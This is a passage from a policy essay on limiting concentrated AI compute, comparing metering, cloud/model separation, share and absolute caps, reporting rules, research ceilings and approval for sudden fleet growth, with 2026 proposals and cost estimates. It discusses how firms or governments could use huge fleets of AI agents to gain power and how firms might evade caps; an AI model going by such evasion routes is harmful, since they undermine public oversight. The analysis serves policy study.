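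Inspectors lack an outside record of a developer's own agents, and metering would give them one, at least if the developer rents all its chips. A regulator could add up the cloud suppliers' bills to find the size of the fleet, though the bills would not show what the instances did or whether a chip was training a model. Such bills already exist for most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity, and separation would create them for DeepMind's.

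Cloud companies could also ration chips by refusing to let any customer exceed a legal limit. Each company sees only its own contracts, so a regulator would have to tell it when a customer's total across all suppliers was close to the limit.

They may not want to do any of this voluntarily. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A press report identified that customer as Anthropic, which Cape Fear Advisors considers sound but not certain. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the two tenants' combined share at more than half. That seems a little high for the third quarter, since Tesla Mag gives 51.9% for SpaceX's whole AI division, including its own AI products. A landlord that gets even a third of its revenue from one customer would lose a great deal of money by cutting that customer off.

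Large tenants are also becoming less dependent on ordinary cloud companies. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic has begun leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated data centres that others operate for it. A financing company has also bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts that company's debt at about $35 billion, of which the chip firm Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. A separation law that named only cloud companies and developers could miss the financing company, which is neither. Because its interest is in collecting rent, it is also unlikely to monitor what the instances do.

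### A veto over other people's workers

A compute provider that can shut down a dangerous fleet of AI systems can also shut down a harmless one. After the Colossus deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that the press release did not mention this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

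The risk would grow as more organisations came to depend on AI labour. If a cloud company hosted the AI instances that ran a hospital system, a newspaper and a tax office, it could put pressure on all three by threatening to suspend the developer of their AI, even without a model of its own. A split that left Google's cloud business intact would create a company that could do this and that held a quarter of the world's AI compute.

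Narechania and Sitaraman recognise that a separated cloud company could still choose its customers or charge some of them prohibitive prices. They therefore also want nondiscrimination rules requiring it to serve all customers at published, uniform prices. They also suggest rules that would make it easier to move between clouds. Some businesses have said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch providers. If switching were easier, a cloud provider would have less power to threaten its customers.

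But a duty to serve everyone conflicts with the hope that cloud companies will restrain dangerous customers, unless the law defines which customers they may refuse. Narechania and Sitaraman themselves suggest that making cloud companies liable for how customers use their services could push them to screen those customers.

Lawmakers could require cloud providers to serve any developer below a compute limit and to stop supplying more chips to any developer above it. They could let a provider suspend a developer in an emergency, provided that a court reviewed the decision within days. These rules would give cloud providers much less discretion and the government more, so they would be a poor safeguard in a country where the government controls the courts.

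### Separating developers from operators

Even under a ban on developing models, a cloud company that stops renting chips to a customer might run an open-weight model on them for its own use. Lawmakers could address this by instead separating firms that develop models from firms that run them.

Part of the industry already works this way, since Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers. OpenAI receives a share of the revenue but, as Epoch AI notes, has no operational control over the chips used to serve those customers.

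If all large-scale inference worked like this, a developer would keep only enough chips to train and test its models. To put a million agents to work on its own research, it would have to buy inference from an operator, like any other customer. The operator would have a record of the order and could refuse it.

Such a split could also reduce a leading developer's head start from using its best models for its own research. Korinek and Vipra suggest, as one remedy, giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most intelligent tools. If a developer could use its newest model at scale only through operators that also offered it to others, its rivals would get the model at the same time.

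The main difficulty, as with an inference cap, is reinforcement learning. A developer would need an allowance for it and could pass off other work as training. Each operator would also need a copy of the weights, giving thieves more places to steal them. And the developer might find it harder to detect misuse if it no longer saw what customers were doing.

Operators would also need limits, because a firm with 5 million H100e and licences for several good models would command more automated labour than any developer does today. The law could forbid operators from directing instances for themselves beyond ordinary business needs, but checking this would require the same evidence about directed use as enforcing an inference cap. Separating developers from operators would do more to stop a developer from building a huge private fleet than separating cloud from models would, but it would be much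 harder to enforce.

### Separation and share caps compared

A compute share cap can apply to the chips a firm owns or to the chips it uses. Use includes training, internal inference and inference served to customers. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and the cap is 10%, or 2 million. An integrated firm owns 5 million, uses 2.5 million for its own models and rents out the rest. A tenant owns none and uses 3 million. A cloud landlord owns 4 million and rents them all out.

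Separating chip, cloud and model businesses would remove an integrated firm's reason to favour its own models, but it would not reduce the number of instances a developer runs or the number of chips a cloud provider can withdraw from its customers. Only a cap on use would reduce the first, and only a cap on ownership would reduce the second, so lawmakers would need both caps to limit both.

| Rule | Integrated firm | Tenant | Cloud landlord |
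|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of cloud and models | Splits into a landlord with 5 million and a developer renting 2.5 million | Keeps its 3 million | Keeps its 4 million |
| 10% cap on ownership | Sells 3 million, but can rent 500,000 to keep its own fleet the same size | Keeps its 3 million, perhaps with new landlords | Sells 2 million |
| 10% cap on use | Cuts its own use by 500,000, but still owns 5 million | Gives up 1 million | Keeps its 4 million |

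## Setting the limit, weighing its costs and comparing lighter rules

The 10% cap in that comparison was only an example. One way to choose a cap is to decide the minimum number of actors that should share the world's AI compute. A 10% cap requires at least ten actors and a 25% cap at least four, though several could be in one country or answer to one government.

Lawmakers must also decide whether to set the cap below the size of the largest existing fleet, which would force its user to reduce it, or above that size, which would affect nobody until a fleet grew to the limit. The higher cap would be easier to pass, but nobody can say exactly when it would start to constrain anyone.

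### When a 25% cap would bind

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example of such a gap, two leading firms start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than the world total each year. They double their share in about 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five.

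The same arithmetic shows when a cap on use would bind a single firm:

years until the cap binds = log(cap / current share) / log(firm's growth factor / world's growth factor)

If OpenAI's share started at 12.5%, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and rose by a third each year, it would reach 25% after 2.4 years, or about mid-2028. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and Epoch AI calls its own version of the calculation naive.

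The date depends partly on what counts as the world's AI compute. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install chips. The table uses the estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and the same growth rates.

| What counts | World total | OpenAI's share at end of 2025 | When a 25% cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running chips, if installation takes six months | 12 million H100e | 14.5% | Late 2027 |
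| Running chips, if installation takes three months | 16 million H100e | 10.9% | Late 2028 |
| All chips sold | 20 million H100e | 8.7% | Autumn 2029 |

The growth rate matters even more. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If chips improve at the same rate as before, its computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year, barely faster than the world's. Starting from a 12.5% share, it would not reach the cap until about 2032.

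Epoch AI also doubts that the leading firms' compute can grow faster than the world's total for long. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion, and once a few developers use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

A share cap also permits a very large fleet. In the mid-2028 example, OpenAI would have about 49 million H100e when it reached the limit, 28 times as many as at the end of 2025. At 15 digital workers per H100e, that is more than 700 million workers if every chip ran models. The cap would stop OpenAI from pulling further ahead of everyone else combined, which matters most when the concern is a research lead. It would not stop a government from replacing its officials, since that takes only a few thousand H100e. To prevent that, lawmakers would need to limit the absolute number of H100e.

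### Why a fixed limit loosens every year

An absolute limit, whether in FLOP/s or H100e, permits more labour each year as models become cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that running costs fall 73-fold a year, but part of that fall comes from better hardware, which doesn't increase the labour that a fixed amount of computation can do. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, and dividing 73 by 1.3 leaves a 56-fold yearly fall from other causes.

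If all of that factor comes from models that need less computation, a cap of 100,000 H100e that allows 1.5 million digital workers today would allow 84 million of the same ability a year later. A regulator would have to halve the cap every two months to keep the number constant. Even at his slower figure of 27-fold per year, the cap would allow about 31 million workers after a year. However, thinner profit margins may explain some of the fall in cost.

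Smaller models are one reason for the change. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model size, relative to the size that would make the best use of training compute, is falling by about half every 15 months. Developers train these smaller models on more data, which costs more at first but makes every later answer cheaper.

Lawmakers could write annual reductions into the law, but the estimates vary too much to fix a schedule. A regulator could instead measure each year how much computation the best available models need for a standard set of tasks, then adjust the cap. Developers would have a reason to hide their most efficient methods from this test. A share cap needs less adjustment, because rivals' models usually come to need less computation too. But a firm that kept a better method to itself would still gain automated workers without using more chips.

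### What a cap costs

Suppose a firm uses 30% of the world's AI compute and a cap forces it down to 25%. It must give up one chip in six. If it cuts service to all its customers by a sixth, and each 1% reduction in supply raises the price by about 1%, the price would rise by about 20%. In practice, the firm would probably cut whatever earned the least per chip, such as its free service, so free users might lose the most.

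A cap on one firm could benefit other buyers of chip time. Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause of the tight chip supply in 2026, when the price of an hour of chip time rose about 30%. Rivals could rent the chips that a capped firm gave up and take over some of its customers. If the rivals' models were nearly as good, the public could lose little from the switch.

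A low absolute cap on every actor would be more expensive, because chips could stand idle if every capable firm had reached its limit. Investors would expect this and build fewer data centres. A cap on all inference would also restrict some useful research. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in that claim.

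Caputo warns that restricting a key input to AI development could itself make the industry more concentrated and invite companies to capture their regulator. Every exemption would be valuable, and the largest firms can spend the most on lobbying for one.

A cap that covered only internal use would avoid most of the harm to customers, if regulators could tell a firm's own work from work for others. But it would also restrict work that most people want AI companies to do. Anthropic has assigned dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to add more than 100 others, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Agents that helped those employees would count as internal use. An exemption for those agents would be as hard to police as one for monitoring, because some projects make models both safer and more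 capable.

### Governments and foreign rivals

Governments will want to exempt their own fleets, especially military ones. Such exemptions would leave out the actors that could most easily use AI workers to escape checks on their power. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A reasonable compromise would count classified fleets but keep their size secret from the public. The legislature could set an allowance for each agency, and an auditor outside the executive could check the totals.

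The usual objection to any domestic limit is that foreign rivals might catch up. InfoCom reports that President Trump has argued for lighter rules for this reason, citing China. But a cap on each actor need not reduce a country's total computing power, since other domestic firms could use the chips the largest one gave up. The country would lose more if its security depended on one very large fleet.

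Amodei would combine domestic rules with tighter export controls. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he supports three bills to strengthen controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and wants to block China's remote access to data centres. Blocking remote access is especially important for a limit on inference, because a foreign government could otherwise rent a fleet without importing any chips.

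Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American AI development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate and worse methods to steal. This argument supports limits on development, but it gives much less support to a cap on the number of instances, which would leave existing American models as useful to copy as before.

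### The proposals of late 2026

Several proposals were under discussion in the United States at the end of 2026. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a rule that ties progress in AI to progress in safety. In a post the same day, OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would base its thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

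A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further by permanently banning artificial superintelligence and requiring government authorisation to develop or distribute other advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, reports that the bill also includes a temporary pause, which would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The bill was still in committee in November.

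As reported, these proposals include no ceiling on the compute used for inference. They would restrict which models a company may build or release, and Amodei's would also restrict when a company may use a new model for research. A company with an approved model could apparently still run as many copies as it liked. Lawmakers could address that gap with rules lighter than a cap, and some of the late-2026 proposals already contain parts of such rules.

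### Reporting how a fleet is used

A reporting rule would require large developers and operators to tell a regulator how many H100e they use for training, outside customers, automated research and other internal work. It could also require them to name their few largest customers. The companies already collect most of this information for billing and planning, so the cost should be modest.

80,000 Hours recommends mandatory transparency about what AI systems can do and how companies use them. Amodei's proposed risk assessments would also cover internal use. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) describes them as taking place before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model. A risk assessment doesn't have to reveal the size of a fleet, so lawmakers would have to ask for that separately. Under Amodei's plan, American states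 could set stricter rules than the federal minimum, so a state could require companies to report fleet sizes before the federal government does.

Reporting gives warning and supplies the figures that every other limit requires, but it doesn't itself restrict anyone. Outside examination can also produce better evidence than companies' own claims. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

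### A ceiling on automated research

Lawmakers who fear a runaway research lead could limit the chips a company uses for automated AI research without restricting its other work. The closest recent proposals limit time instead. Amodei suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

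A company can keep using its previous model while it waits, so the delay to its research is shorter than the waiting period. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster. A 14-day wait sets the company back a little over two days, and a 90-day wait sets it back 15. If the new model doubled the pace of research, the delays would be 7 and 45 days. Waiting periods therefore have the greatest effect when AI is improving itself fastest, but they only postpone each step.

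Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that self-improvement, once it takes off, might need six more generations of Claude, and six such waits would add up to only twelve weeks. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a stricter rule, a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

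A ceiling on chips would continue to apply after a waiting period ended. It would have to cover both experiments and automated researchers, since a firm short of one can often still make progress by using more of the other. It would therefore limit AI research in general, including research led by people. The ceiling could keep one developer from outpacing its rivals by running far more automated researchers, but that developer could still run millions of agents as lobbyists or office staff.

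### Access for outsiders

Lawmakers could let others use the leading developer's best models instead of slowing that developer down. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the most capable systems widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. Rivals could then use the same tools for their own research, and critics could use them to answer a company's arguments or examine its conduct.

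Access to a model is little use without the chips to run it. If OpenAI had reserved 5% of its inference capacity for outsiders at the end of 2025, those outsiders would have had about 43,500 H100e, enough to run some 650,000 digital workers. A legislature or a group of universities could do a great deal with that. But OpenAI could still have directed a larger fleet for itself, and the reservation would have done nothing to stop a government from replacing its staff with digital workers.

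Wider access to models can conflict with safety. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. If a company holds back a model from the public but uses it heavily internally, the gap between the company and everyone else grows. A law could forbid large-scale internal use of a new model until the trusted outsiders have access. If the model is too dangerous even for those outsiders, there is good reason to restrict the company's own use of it as well.

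### Approval for sudden changes

The fourth lighter rule addresses a company that quickly shifts computing capacity from its customers to a private AI workforce. The closest proposal is Caputo's, which would have cloud companies report unusually large inference jobs unless someone has authorised them. A reallocation rule would instead apply to the developer and limit how fast its internal fleet may grow.

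The developer described earlier has 500,000 H100e for customers and 100,000 for internal use. If it needed outside approval to increase internal use by more than 5% of its total fleet in a month, it could move up to 30,000 H100e a month without approval. Moving all the customers' chips would take 17 months, long enough for people to notice and object. The rule should count chips from every source, including new purchases and postponed training runs. Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks in late 2026, and a developer in that position could use the idle chips to run its own agents.

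Most large changes would have ordinary explanations, such as a product launch or the start of a training run, so the approving body would have to answer quickly. It should also be independent of the government in power, which might otherwise approve requests from its friends and refuse those from its critics.

Anthropic's draft federal bill offers a possible procedure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that outside evaluators would alert the Commerce Department to a serious danger within 72 hours, and that the department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt a model's release. The bill would not cover a private AI workforce, because it applies to biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control that risk killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage.

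Like any limit on use, this rule mainly restrains companies that intend to obey the law. It would be stronger if the chips' owner also had to consent to the change, or if the hardware required a second party's permission.

### Matching the rule to the feared use

To find the narrowest rule that would work, lawmakers could go through these steps:

1. Name the feared use and the actor. A company that automates research and a ministry that replaces its officials need different limits.
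2. Estimate the smallest fleet that would be dangerous. If ordinary businesses need fleets of that size, a compute limit is the wrong tool.
3. Ask how quickly the actor could do the harm. Reports every three months are no help against a plan that takes a week.
4. Choose the lightest rule that reaches the use, and check that inspectors could enforce it against that actor.
5. Move to a heavier rule only if the actor could defeat the lighter one.

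The results differ a good deal for workers, researchers and persuaders:

| Feared use | Narrowest rule that reaches it | Heavier rule if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A company's private workforce | Reports on internal use, plus approval for sudden growth | Cap on directed use |
| A government's replacement for its officials | A low absolute limit for each agency, set by the legislature and checked outside the executive | Required human approval of agents' actions |
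| Automated researchers who build a lasting lead | Ceiling on research chips, with experiments included | Share cap on all the compute an actor uses |
| Persuaders | Disclosure of how public models are instructed to argue, plus access for opponents | Restrictions on automated political campaigns |

The second step rules out an inference cap for persuaders, since a national campaign needs so little compute. Disclosure is more promising because the greatest danger comes from a supplier whose models already talk to much of the public. For researchers, lawmakers could start with guaranteed access if they think rivals with the same model would catch up. They would need the ceiling if the leader's advantage came from its chips.

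If someone suddenly seized a whole fleet, only a limit on the chips an actor holds beforehand would still help. That limit is also one of the most burdensome, because it restricts capacity that serves the public every day. Lawmakers should therefore judge how likely such a seizure is before adopting the limit and, if they adopt it, set it low enough to make a difference.
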